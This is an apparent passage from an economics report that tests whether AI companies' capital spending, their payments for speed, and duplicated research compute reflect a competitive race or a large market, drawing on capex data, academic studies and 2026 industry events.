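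In Doraszelski's model, knowledge from past research improves a firm's chances of winning, and the firm that is behind eventually works harder than the leader. When a rival's knowledge grows, a firm increases its research effort if it already has a lot of knowledge and reduces it otherwise. The average response across firms could therefore be close to zero even if every firm reacted strongly, which is another reason a weak correlation does not rule out a race.

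### AI budgets rise together

The table shows annual capex growth, calculated from the rounded figures given earlier, so the rates can be off by a few percentage points. The 2026 column uses the midpoint of October guidance, except for Microsoft, whose annual figures are all for fiscal years. The last column compares the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025, and most of its figures come from Fitzgerald.

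| Growth in capex, percent | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −17 | 57 | 59 | 67 | 118 |
| Alphabet | 3 | 66 | 72 | 120 | 114 |
| Meta | −10 | 39 | 85 | 94 | 80 |
| Microsoft | 17 | 57 | 48 | 80 | 30 |

Spending fell or barely grew at three of the four companies in 2023, and it has grown quickly at all four since. We would expect this pattern if the companies were matching one another, but also if ChatGPT's success in late 2022 separately convinced each of them that AI would be a large market.

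Meta's spending grew the slowest of the four firms in 2024 and the fastest in 2025. That resembles a trailing firm catching up, as in Lerner's study, but Meta also started from the smallest budget.

A constructed example shows why the common rise is such weak evidence. Suppose two companies change their spending by I₁ and I₂. Each responds to shared news c, to news u that concerns only itself, and to the other's spending, with strength b:

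I₁ = c + u₁ + b·I₂

I₂ = c + u₂ + b·I₁

If v is the variance of the shared news divided by the variance of each company's own news, the correlation between their spending is

[(1 + b)²v + 2b] / [(1 + b)²v + 1 + b²]

Three very different pairs of companies then produce the same correlation.

| | Reaction b | Variance ratio v | Correlation | Change at company 2 when company 1 alone gets news worth $10 billion |
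|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies ignore each other | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Companies match each other | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | +$6.7 billion |
| Companies retreat when the other expands | −0.5 | 40 | 0.8 | −$6.7 billion |

Only the last column distinguishes the three, so a researcher needs an event that changes one company's spending without otherwise affecting its rivals.

Subtracting the industry average from each company's growth rate, a common way to remove shared shocks, does not work with so few companies. If three companies' growth rates were unrelated, subtracting their average would still produce a correlation of −0.5 between any two of them, because when one is above the average, the others must on average be below it. With ten companies, the distortion is only about −0.1. Capex is also a company total, the kind of data Cockburn and Henderson warned against using. Each lab's spending on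 particular kinds of research, such as coding or video models, would be closer to their data, but the companies do not publish it.

### How to find a shock that hits one company

Bustamante and Frésard (2017) address the problem for ordinary firms in *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?* Their example has two furniture makers, one in Austin and one in Boston. When Boston firms in unrelated industries, such as footwear, invest more, the Boston furniture maker tends to invest more too, because it picks up local business news. The Austin firm does not hear this news directly, so if it also invests more, it is probably responding to its Boston rival.

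Using data on more than 6,000 public companies from 1996 to 2011, Bustamante and Frésard estimated that a typical increase in competitors' investment (one standard deviation) raised a firm's own investment by 10 percent. The effect disappeared when they replaced the real competitors with random firms from the same cities in unrelated industries. In the published version of their paper (2021), they reported that the positive response holds across a large majority of sectors.

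Firms do react to each other, but not necessarily because they are racing. Bustamante and Frésard attribute the reaction to firms that are unsure about future demand learning from their competitors' investment. The effect was stronger among smaller firms with less precise information. Such learning can improve decisions, but it can also contribute to a bubble if each company takes the others' spending as proof of demand that none of them has seen.

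Their method would not work well for AI. Microsoft and Amazon are both based in the Seattle area, and Alphabet and Meta are both in Silicon Valley. News about AI also reaches all of them within hours. Researchers have to look at individual events instead.

### Microsoft's late deliveries

Microsoft's $5 billion cut in October 2026 is close to an ideal event for this test, because it was caused by outside suppliers delivering late rather than by news about demand for AI. Fitzgerald shows that Amazon and Alphabet left their guidance unchanged that month, while Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion.

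Microsoft's rivals did not appear to follow its cut, but this is compatible with either no reaction or a fairly strong one. If companies matched each other with b = 0.5, a $5 billion cut at Microsoft would lead a rival to cut about $2.5 billion, which would be hard to detect within Alphabet's $10 billion-wide guidance range. The rivals also had only two months of the year left to change their plans.

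Such tests are even harder because firms adjust their spending slowly. Alphabet ended the third quarter with $924 billion in future purchase commitments, so it may take years for a rival's announcement to affect its spending much. A useful test would track rivals' spending over several budget cycles after one company has a large, lasting setback.

A setback also has to change the company's own spending before anyone can study how its rivals respond. Alphabet paid a European Commission fine in the third quarter, which reduced its cash flow for reasons unrelated to AI demand. But it did not change its capex guidance, so its rivals had no change in planned spending to respond to.

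### The order of forecast revisions

If companies react to each other, one should revise its spending forecast first and the others should follow. Between January and July 2026, the midpoint of the forecast rose by 10 percent at Amazon, 11 percent at Alphabet and 10 percent at Meta. Meta moved early, raising its forecast by $10 billion in April. Amazon's forecast was still $200 billion in June and rose to $220 billion in July.

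This looks like firms matching their rivals' spending, but the higher component prices behind Meta's April increase could explain it just as well, since its rivals buy similar components. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of a data centre's cost, so a 15 percent rise in its price would raise budgets by 10 percent.

Forecasts in gigawatts would remove the effect of prices. Announcement dates are a poor guide to who moved first, because the companies report results within days of each other and have usually made their decisions weeks earlier. It would be more useful to know when each board approved its budget and what the board knew about its rivals by then.

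### The DeepSeek release

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed nearly as well as the best American models and seemed far cheaper to develop. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost 17 percent of its market value in one day because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought.

According to a Goldman Sachs analysis cited in *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026), analysts had expected hyperscalers' capital spending to grow by about 20 percent in 2025. The five companies' capital spending grew by 69 percent.

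A race could explain this, because a strong new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. A large market could also explain it, because cheaper AI may attract so many more users that total demand for computing rises. DeepSeek's release cannot separate the two explanations, because it changed the number of rivals and the state of the technology at the same time, and it affected every company.

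Gilbert describes the same difficulty with dishwashers. American dishwasher patents rose from about 80 a year before 1985 to about 300 in 2004, while new suppliers entered the market. Some were European firms that brought new ideas, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of competition.

Analysts had also predicted growth of roughly 20 percent for 2024, but it exceeded 50 percent. The 2025 surprise was therefore not unusual, and DeepSeek may have had little to do with it. The episode is only weak evidence against the version of the bubble reading in which capex closely follows share prices, because share prices fell only briefly.

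### Apple's restraint

Apple reported capital spending of about $13 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, less than a tenth of Amazon's, although it could have afforded far more. In January 2026 it announced that it would base its own AI models on Google's Gemini models, so it is buying access to a frontier model instead of trying to build the best one.

Goswami argues that heavy investment is the dominant choice for any large firm, because overspending costs only money while falling behind threatens the firm's existence. Apple's choice not to invest heavily is evidence that this doesn't hold for every large technology company. It is weaker evidence about Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which sell cloud computing and would lose customers directly if they ran short of capacity. Apple mainly sells devices, and people can use any company's AI on an iPhone.

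Apple's restraint is therefore equally consistent with a race in which it has less to lose and a market in which companies build data centres because they have cloud customers. A better test would compare two cloud companies with similar customers, where only one of the companies faced a strong rival.

Goswami's argument also shows that any reaction test can miss overspending. If investing heavily is the best choice whatever rivals do, a company will not change its plans when a rival changes its own. All the companies could then be overspending in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off, and a researcher would find no reactions.

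### What executives say about under-investing

On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of investing too little was far greater than the risk of investing too much. He said the infrastructure would last a long time and Alphabet could use it across its businesses, while failing to stay at the front would do more damage. On Meta's call a week later, Mark Zuckerberg said he would rather build capacity too early than too late, because new projects take so long.

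A company with no rivals could reason the same way, although people often quote such remarks as admissions of a race. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will bring in $30 billion if demand is high and nothing if demand is low. A monopolist would sensibly build it if the chance of high demand were above one in three, even if it would probably lose the money.

Pichai's concern about staying at the front involves rivals, while Zuckerberg's point about construction times does not, although rivalry could make a delay more damaging. To show that rivals drive the spending, an executive would have to say that the company would build less if its competitors built less. Even that would not show that total spending is above the social optimum, since a company can react to its rivals and still invest too little.

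By October 2026, executives were talking more about customers. On its earnings call, Amazon said it believed AWS could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, and described its spending as a response to a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. This supports the large-market reading if the forecast rests on firm orders. But the executives were speaking to shareholders, who would rather hear about demand than about an expensive contest. Amazon's cloud sales over the next two years will be better evidence than its forecast.

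Goswami reports that Pichai told the BBC in November 2025 that the AI investment boom contained "elements of irrationality" and that no company would be immune if a bubble burst. This remark is more credible than praise for the boom would be, because it could hurt Alphabet's share price. But it is still an opinion about the industry, and Alphabet plans to more than double its 2025 capital spending in 2026.

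### Calls to slow down together

In 2026, people at the leading labs began to say openly that competition made it hard to slow down. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It urged the American government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that senior staff signed a statement that month, probably the same petition, acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

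On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry a few days earlier and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with Amodei on the day his essay was published.

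Amodei worried that talks between competitors could break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between rivals. He asked the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or new legislation. He also said that OpenAI would match a commitment Anthropic had made about evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). This was a case of one lab publicly matching another, but on safety rather than spending.

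These statements are more direct evidence of racing than anything in the capex figures. People who are willing to slow down together but not alone are describing a prisoner's dilemma. However, their statements are about the pace of AI development, and much of the capex pays for serving customers.

The hyperscalers' plans also hardly changed. Six weeks after Amodei's essay, Alphabet still expected its capex to increase significantly in 2027, and Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more". Either the labs had not yet slowed, or the hyperscalers' spending does not depend much on the labs' pace.

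Companies can also want a joint slowdown for reasons unrelated to the public interest. Firms in almost any market would earn more if they all held back, because scarcity keeps prices high. This makes the constructed race and large market from the first section hard to tell apart. In both, four companies invest $306 billion when each decides alone but would maximise their combined profit by investing $100 billion.

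| Billions of dollars | Race (A = 20, θ = 1) | Large market (A = 40, θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined profit when each decides alone | 44 | 44 |
| Combined profit if they agree to invest 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Socially optimal investment | 100 | 400 |
| Effect of the agreement on society's net benefit | +56 | −94 |

The companies gain $56 billion from the agreement in both cases, so they would be equally eager for it. But the agreement brings investment to the social optimum in the race, while in the large market it cuts investment that was already too low. The example leaves out the danger of developing AI too quickly, which is the main reason the lab leaders give for slowing down and could justify doing so in both cases.

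Individual labs have narrower interests too. A leading lab might want a slowdown that preserves its lead, and a lab short of money might want a pause in the bidding. Established labs could benefit from safety rules that are expensive for new competitors to follow. A lab leader who blames competition also makes his own company's pace look less like a choice. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that President Trump, who rejected the calls for regulation, questioned the industry leaders' motives.

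The employees' statement is somewhat more credible because many of them hold shares that could lose value in a slowdown. But they could also benefit, since the statement asks for a limit on automated AI development, which could replace AI researchers.

### The antitrust lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly through public statements on 12 September, and that the agreement would reduce the value of AI subscriptions. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down on its own.

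The plaintiffs and the lab leaders agree that competition speeds up AI development, but they disagree about whether the extra speed is good. The plaintiffs' claim is not independent evidence, because to win they must show that an agreement would slow progress. A victory would not show that the current pace is socially optimal, because the case concerns harm to subscribers, and a slower pace could be worse for them but better for society as a whole.

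The lawsuit could eventually produce better evidence than any public statement. If it reaches the point where the companies hand over internal documents, these may show whether managers raised budgets after a rival's announcement, and whether they discussed customers' orders or the fear of falling behind. They would be closer to the programme-level records that Cockburn and Henderson had, but would cover only one of the four big capex spenders, since Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are not defendants.

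## Testing whether firms pay too much to be early

A company can race without reacting to what its rivals do in a given year, by paying heavily to get ahead of them. To test for this, a researcher first finds what the company pays to have something sooner, then estimates how much of the value of being early is new and how much is taken from rivals.

Suppose a company can buy computing for $100 million today or $70 million in a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that $70 million is worth about $64 million now, so buying a year early costs about $36 million. In that first year the computing brings in $45 million after running costs, $25 million from work that nobody would otherwise have done and $20 million from customers who would otherwise have paid a rival. The company gains about $9 million by buying early, but society loses about $11 million because it spends $36 million to get $25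 million of new value.

In this example, racing explains the waste only if being early costs between $25 million and $45 million. If it costs less than $25 million, hurrying is good for everyone. If it costs more than $45 million, the company loses money too, and a forecasting mistake or a bubble is a likelier explanation.

The early buyer also has to replace its machines a year sooner. If machines last six years and prices keep falling at the same rate, this raises the cost of being early from $36 million to $39 million.

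### How quickly computing gets cheaper

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that from 2023 to the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year, after inflation. The same computing therefore cost about a third less a year later, close to the fall assumed above. But performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips.

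The table applies these rates to the $100 million purchase, keeping first-year revenue the same and treating the 10 percent discount rate as an after-inflation rate. The 36 and 66 percent rates are the ends of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval.

| Yearly gain in performance per dollar | Price a year later, $ million | Cost of being a year early, $ million | Company's gain or loss, $ million | Society's gain or loss, $ million |
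|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (2023 to mid-2024) | 94 | 14 | +31 | +11 |
| 36% | 74 | 33 | +12 | −8 |
| 49% (average) | 67 | 39 | +6 | −14 |
| 66% | 60 | 45 | 0 | −20 |
| 100% (mid-2024 to end of 2025) | 50 | 55 | −10 | −30 |

The same purchase benefits everyone in the slow period but hurts even the buyer in the fast one. A researcher therefore needs to know what future chip prices buyers expected when they ordered, which is harder to find out than what chips later cost.

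Buyers who wait gain mainly by getting a newer model, because the price of a given chip falls little. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. A company that bought H100s at the end of 2023 could have had about twice the performance per dollar by waiting a year for the GB200, a Blackwell chip, if it could get one. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers were still spending far more on H100-class chips than on GB200s.

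Epoch AI's estimate covers only chips, and buildings and power connections do not get cheaper as chips do. If a third of the price of a $100 million data centre does not fall, having it a year early costs about $29 million instead of $39 million. But newer chips also do more work with the same electricity, so a company that waits needs less building and power for the same computing. Alphabet (2026) told investors in November that its latest AI chips deliver up to twice the performance per watt of the previous generation. The estimate also does not cover the 2026 rise in component prices, which probably reduced the benefit of waiting.

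A larger correction is needed because prices exceed resource costs. In the earlier server example, $100 of spending used up $52 of resources. If resource costs fall as fast as prices, having the $100 million of computing a year early costs society only about $20 million. That is less than the $25 million of new value, so the purchase is socially worthwhile. A test based on market prices can therefore indicate waste where there is none, unless supply is so scarce that the high price reflects what other buyers give up.

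### Paying more for electricity

The price of speed is easiest to see in electricity. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* reports that a data centre can wait as long as seven years for a grid connection. It identified 46 data centres, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts, that plan to build their own power plants. Most on-site projects use gas. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, puts the cost of on-site power at $100–165 per megawatt-hour, against $90–95 for grid alternatives. It finds that developers choose equipment based on delivery time, which is about 90 days for fuel cells and three to seven years for heavy turbines.

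This premium can reach 83 percent, but electricity is only 10–15 percent of the total cost of owning a data centre. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* argues that developers have good reason to pay double for electricity if doing so lets them earn revenue sooner. Even with expensive gas equipment, it estimates the premium at 2–6 percent of annual revenue, which ranges from $9 million to $25 million per megawatt.

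Paying this premium for on-site gas is weak evidence of a race, because a company with no rivals would pay it too if its chips had already arrived. At the construction costs given earlier, each megawatt of capacity contains about $28 million of computing equipment. Leaving that equipment idle for a year wastes about $11 million, since the company could have bought the same computing later for much less. The highest premium in Rabobank's range is about $0.7 million per megawatt a year.

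The decision to have chips ready by that date at all is more informative. Bringing a whole one-megawatt project forward by a year costs about $11 million for the equipment and $1.2 million in interest on the building and power connection. On-site gas adds a total premium of $0.5–0.7 million, based on the estimate in a follow-up Rabobank report that power from gas engines costs about $107 per megawatt-hour over five years. The project also needs about $0.8 million of electricity at grid prices in its first year, so being early costs between $13 million and $14 million.

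By hurrying, the company would lose money at the bottom of Modo Energy's revenue range and gain more than $11 million at the top. At the top of the range, society would also gain unless more than about 45 percent of the revenue came from rivals. Counting suppliers' profits and the value customers get beyond what they pay would raise that threshold. The most important figure for this test is the share of revenue taken from rivals, which company accounts do not contain.

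Plans for on-site power also overstate how much speed companies have bought. Cleanview (2026) expects only 2.8–3.2 gigawatts to be operating by the end of 2026, partly because of permitting delays. New Mexico, for example, blocked a gas pipeline that would have supplied a 2.45-gigawatt plant for Stargate, a data centre project of OpenAI and Oracle.

What firms pay for faster construction is harder to observe, because overtime rates and bonuses for early completion are usually in private contracts. Some ways of saving time use few extra resources, even if rivalry prompts them. Alphabet says that standardised contracts have cut the time it needs to negotiate power purchases by about 80 percent. It has also agreed to use less electricity when the grid is under strain, which lets it connect sooner. However, faster AI development may reduce safety, a harm that construction budgets don't include.

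### Committing years ahead

Companies also pay for speed by committing to purchases years in advance. Alphabet had $811 billion of these commitments at the end of June 2026, according to Chang (2026), *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*. By the end of September it had $924 billion, an increase of more than twice its capex for those three months.

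*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the total includes video rights as well as chips, servers and electricity. Alphabet has separately signed $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have not started. It has also provided $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar support for other companies' data centres and power equipment. Alphabet pays out on these guarantees only if a tenant fails to pay, so it is taking on risk in exchange for early construction.

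The main drawback of committing early is that the company can't wait for news about demand. Suppose it can order equipment now for $100 million, to be paid on delivery in two years. If it waits and demand turns out strong, it will have to pay $130 million because the equipment will be scarce. If demand is weak, it will buy nothing. Ignoring interest, even a company with no rivals would spend less on average by ordering now if the chance of strong demand is above 77 percent. That threshold falls to 63 percent if the company could resell unwanted equipment for $50 million.

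Customers' contracts give some idea of how confident a company can be about demand. Rijo reports that Alphabet had a revenue backlog (signed contracts it has yet to fulfil) of $567.7 billion, about 61 percent of its purchase commitments. The remaining commitments are not necessarily speculative, because Alphabet uses much of its computing for its own products. But $16.8 billion of the backlog comes from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake, so not all of the backlog is independent demand.

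The social value of advance orders depends on how suppliers respond. If an order leads a chipmaker to build another factory, it can make computing cheaper for everyone later. If factories are already full, the order only moves one buyer ahead of others in the queue. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) says that makers of the gas turbines used in gas export plants have order backlogs of three to five years, and that damaged plants in Qatar need repairs. Data centres could delay those repairs if they compete for the same production slots. A company may also order early to discourage its rivals from expanding, and early commitment also plays a role in the BIS model of the AI race.

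### Amazon's case for building now

On Amazon's October earnings call, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, defended the timing of the company's spending. Fitzgerald quotes him as saying that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in". Jassy added that Amazon could fund its plan.

Amazon's realistic alternative is to build some of the capacity a year or two later. At Epoch AI's average rate, waiting one year cuts the cost of the same computing by a third. Amazon can afford its plan, but that does not make building earlier worth the extra cost. 鲍 reports that Jassy also said Amazon must invest to keep its leadership. Leadership is valuable to Amazon partly because its rivals don't have it.

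Amazon's best evidence is that customers are waiting for capacity. Jassy said the company installs an AI accelerator (a chip for AI computing) about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year, and that customers take the capacity almost as soon as it is ready. AWS's revenue growth rose from 37 percent in the second quarter (Fortune 2026) to 39 percent in the third, and its backlog reached $578 billion. When Amazon still planned to spend $200 billion on capex in 2026, it said customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the AWS part, much of which would earn revenue in 2027 and 2028. If those customers would otherwise have gone without computing, most of the first-year value is new, and a monopolist would also build early.

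However, some of the waiting customers are themselves racing. Amazon gives the example of a commitment of more than $100 billion from OpenAI. If OpenAI wants computing early mainly to get ahead of Anthropic, the hurry can be socially wasteful even if Amazon sells every hour of computing at a profit. For capacity that labs rent, the test has to measure what the lab gains from having it sooner.

Scarce supply is another reason for companies to buy early. S&P Global's *Necessity breeds invention* (2026) says that delays in connecting to the grid force developers to invest in on-site gas. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, likewise argues that limited grid supply pushes the largest buyers towards on-site gas. On-site power adds to the total supply of electricity. But when chip factories are at full output, if Amazon pays extra to get chips sooner for its waiting customers, Microsoft's customers may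 have to wait longer, though the extra payment is mostly a transfer to suppliers. A high price for speed therefore doesn't prove that companies are racing, or measure the harm if they are.

### Rushed work in structural biology

Racing can also do harm because people do worse work when they hurry. The best measurements of this effect come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein (2025) use this database in *Race to the Bottom*. Unusually, it includes objective measures of how well each team did its work, and dates that show when two teams were working on the same protein.

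In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist decides how long to work on a project, m, before publishing. Longer work raises its quality, Q(m), but gives a rival more time to publish first. If P is the project's scientific potential, r the discount rate, π the chance of finishing first, and w and l the shares of credit for the winner and loser, she chooses m to maximise

e^(−rm)·P·Q(m)·[πw + (1−π)l]

A scientist publishes sooner when a rival is more likely to be working on the project, or when the gap between w and l is larger. Projects with high potential attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work.

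To test this, Hill and Stein built a sample of 20,434 newly discovered protein structures. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting its future citations from facts known before anyone had solved its structure. They counted a race when a losing team deposited its structure before the winner's became public. Then they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

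| | Difference for high-potential proteins |
|---|---|
| Chance of being in a race | 3.8 percentage points higher, from a base of about 6 percent |
| Time from collecting data to depositing the structure | About two and a half months shorter, from a base of about 1.8 years |
| Quality index | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

Hill and Stein tested whether the quality gap arises because important proteins are harder to solve. Controlling for the size and complexity of the structures shrank the gap by only about 10 percent. They also looked at publicly funded structural-genomics groups, whose job was to cover a wide variety of proteins and who published only about 20 percent of their structures in journals. If difficulty explained the gap, the quality of these groups' structures should have fallen just as much as potential rose, but it fell less.

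The evidence is weaker on speed than on quality. When Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead researcher, the quality gap remained, but the difference in time was no longer statistically significant. Their dates exclude the time spent growing protein crystals, which is often the slowest step. They also ran a survey experiment in several fields, in which scientists told to expect more competition said they would work faster and run fewer checks.

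Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment, which costs about $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent $2.3–6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that others had rushed, or $1.5–8.8 billion with a wider range of cost assumptions. Doing the work carefully the first time would have been cheaper. These estimates don't subtract any benefit other scientists got from having the first version sooner.

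The incentive to rush probably carries over to AI labs, which also work in secret and compete hardest on the most valuable problems. It does not require a winner-take-all prize, so a lab that expects to earn something from second place may still cut corners to come first. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a protein structure were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, though winners got more attention.

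The size of the effect does not carry over to AI. Teams studying a protein are all looking for the same structure, while AI models differ and customers pay to use them before the next version arrives, so an early release may create more value than an early protein structure. AI also has no agreed measures of quality like those in the protein database. Buying chips early does not make the chips worse, so the study applies to research and testing but has little bearing on most capital spending.

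A comparison group like Hill and Stein's would also help in studying AI spending. A public computing centre that buys the same chips but does not compete for market share could serve as a rough equivalent of the structural-genomics groups. If companies consistently paid much more than such centres to receive the same generation of chips a few months earlier, and had no more users waiting than the centres did, that would be stronger evidence of racing than a premium without this comparison.

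## Testing how much research and training is duplicated

When two teams in Hill and Stein's data raced to solve the structure of the same protein, one largely repeated the other's work. AI labs may duplicate work on a much larger scale, because they pursue similar goals and keep most of their research secret. A lab's work is wasteful duplication if it adds no knowledge, does not raise the chance that somebody succeeds, and does not give customers useful competition.

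By this definition, a lot of similar-looking work is useful, including attempts to reach the same goal by different routes. A second data centre that runs the same kind of model is not a duplicate if it serves other customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve its users. Only the other half, its research compute (the computing a lab uses to develop models), could have gone to repeating another lab's research.

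### When parallel attempts are worth making

Suppose four labs each have a 40 percent chance of solving a problem. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n labs succeeds is 1 − 0.6^n, or about 87 percent for four labs. If they all try the same method, they succeed or fail together, so the chance stays at 40 percent.

| Labs trying | Chance of a solution, independent attempts | Added by the last lab, percentage points | Chance of a solution, identical attempts | Added by the last lab, percentage points |
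|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0 | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 64.0% | 24.0 | 40% | 0 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 14.4 | 40% | 0 |
| 4 | 87.0% | 8.6 | 40% | 0 |

Real attempts probably lie somewhere between these extremes. If a solution is worth $1 billion to society and each attempt costs $50 million, a fourth independent attempt adds about $86 million of expected value and is worth making. But if there is an even chance that all four labs have picked the same method, the fourth attempt adds only about $43 million, and society would do better without it.

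The fourth lab may go ahead anyway. Suppose one lab collects the whole $1 billion, and each successful lab has an equal chance of being the one that does. Each of the four labs expects $218 million if their methods are independent and $100 million if they are identical. Both sums are well above the $50 million cost, even though an identical attempt adds nothing for society.

The labs could also take turns and stop at the first success. They would need 2.2 attempts on average instead of four, but they would often find the solution later. Running the attempts at the same time therefore uses extra resources to save time, even when the attempts are independent. Repeating an experiment can also be useful because it shows whether the first result was luck.

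### Where research compute goes

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much labs spend on final training runs, which produce the models they release. The rest of the labs' research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data (AI-generated training examples), and models they never release.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
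| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final training runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

The Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu matched that spending to the models each company released about a quarter later. They converted the arithmetic operations used in training into dollars by assuming what share of a chip's peak speed the labs achieved and what an hour of chip time cost, mostly between $1.50 and $3. They ran 50,000 simulations to see how much the results depended on these assumptions.

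The estimates are rough. Training MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 could have cost between $5 million and $51 million, and without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of the company's spending falls to about 12 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. Z.ai's reported spending leaves out research on its own hardware, so its share may be too high. OpenAI's share comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, which relied on reports of the company's expenses. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the money. None of these problems looks big enough to mean that final runs took most of the spending.

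This limits what labs could save by sharing finished models. Suppose four equal labs each spend 10 percent of their research compute on final runs. If one of them trained a model for all four, avoiding the other three final runs would save 7.5 percent of their combined research compute. If each lab spent MiniMax's share on final runs, the saving would be 17 percent. Both savings would be smaller if one model could not replace all four.

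Most of the possible duplication is therefore in the other 90 percent, which outsiders cannot see. If a third of that work repeats what another lab has already done, duplication uses 30 percent of research compute. If a twentieth does, it uses 4.5 percent. No public data show which figure is closer to the truth.

Computing shares do, however, give a rough upper limit on the waste. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five biggest frontier labs together probably used less than half. If the other four used the same share of their computing for research as OpenAI did, research at the five labs took less than a quarter of the world total. OpenAI had about 28 percent of the five labs' computing. Even if all the research at the other four had repeated OpenAI's, the duplication would have used at most about 18 percent of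 the world's AI computing.

The ceiling has probably risen since, because OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to add computing faster than the rest of the world in 2026. The ceiling also leaves out smaller labs. But duplicated research alone could not have made most AI computing wasteful in 2025.

### Counting large training runs

Counting very large training runs might seem simpler. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that may have. That list ends in mid-2025, and Epoch AI's later data add at least three models above the threshold: Grok 4, GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The true number at the end of 2026 must be higher.

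A dozen developers trained the 33 models, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them. Many of these are successive generations from one lab, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they are not evidence that rivals repeated each other's work. The list also includes models that make video, which cannot replace a model that writes code. It may also count some training twice, since OpenAI probably built o1 on one of its earlier models.

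The runs also differ greatly in size. Training xAI's Grok-3 took about 46 times as many operations as training Inflection-2, and accounted for more than a third of the total for the 25 models with a numerical estimate. Many of these estimates are uncertain. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers the computation from test scores. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when it was tried on models with known figures.

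A run of 10^25 operations is also no longer expensive. It costs about $22 million if chips run at 25 percent of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour, both within Denain and Wu's ranges. OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute could have paid for more than 200 such runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above this threshold by the end of 2028. Much of that growth would come from cheaper computing and could happen without an increase in wasted work.

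### How quickly labs catch up

Labs need not repeat a discovery if they can learn from whoever made it, so fast copying would be a sign of large spillovers. The best-known case is the reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 the following January, 130 days behind the frontier by the measure in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

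Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the operations used for OpenAI's o1, although the o1 figure is speculative. It also reports that academics came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design.

However, a short delay may also mean that the followers were already working on the same idea, in which case it is evidence of parallel research rather than copying. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic had probably done much of the groundwork already.

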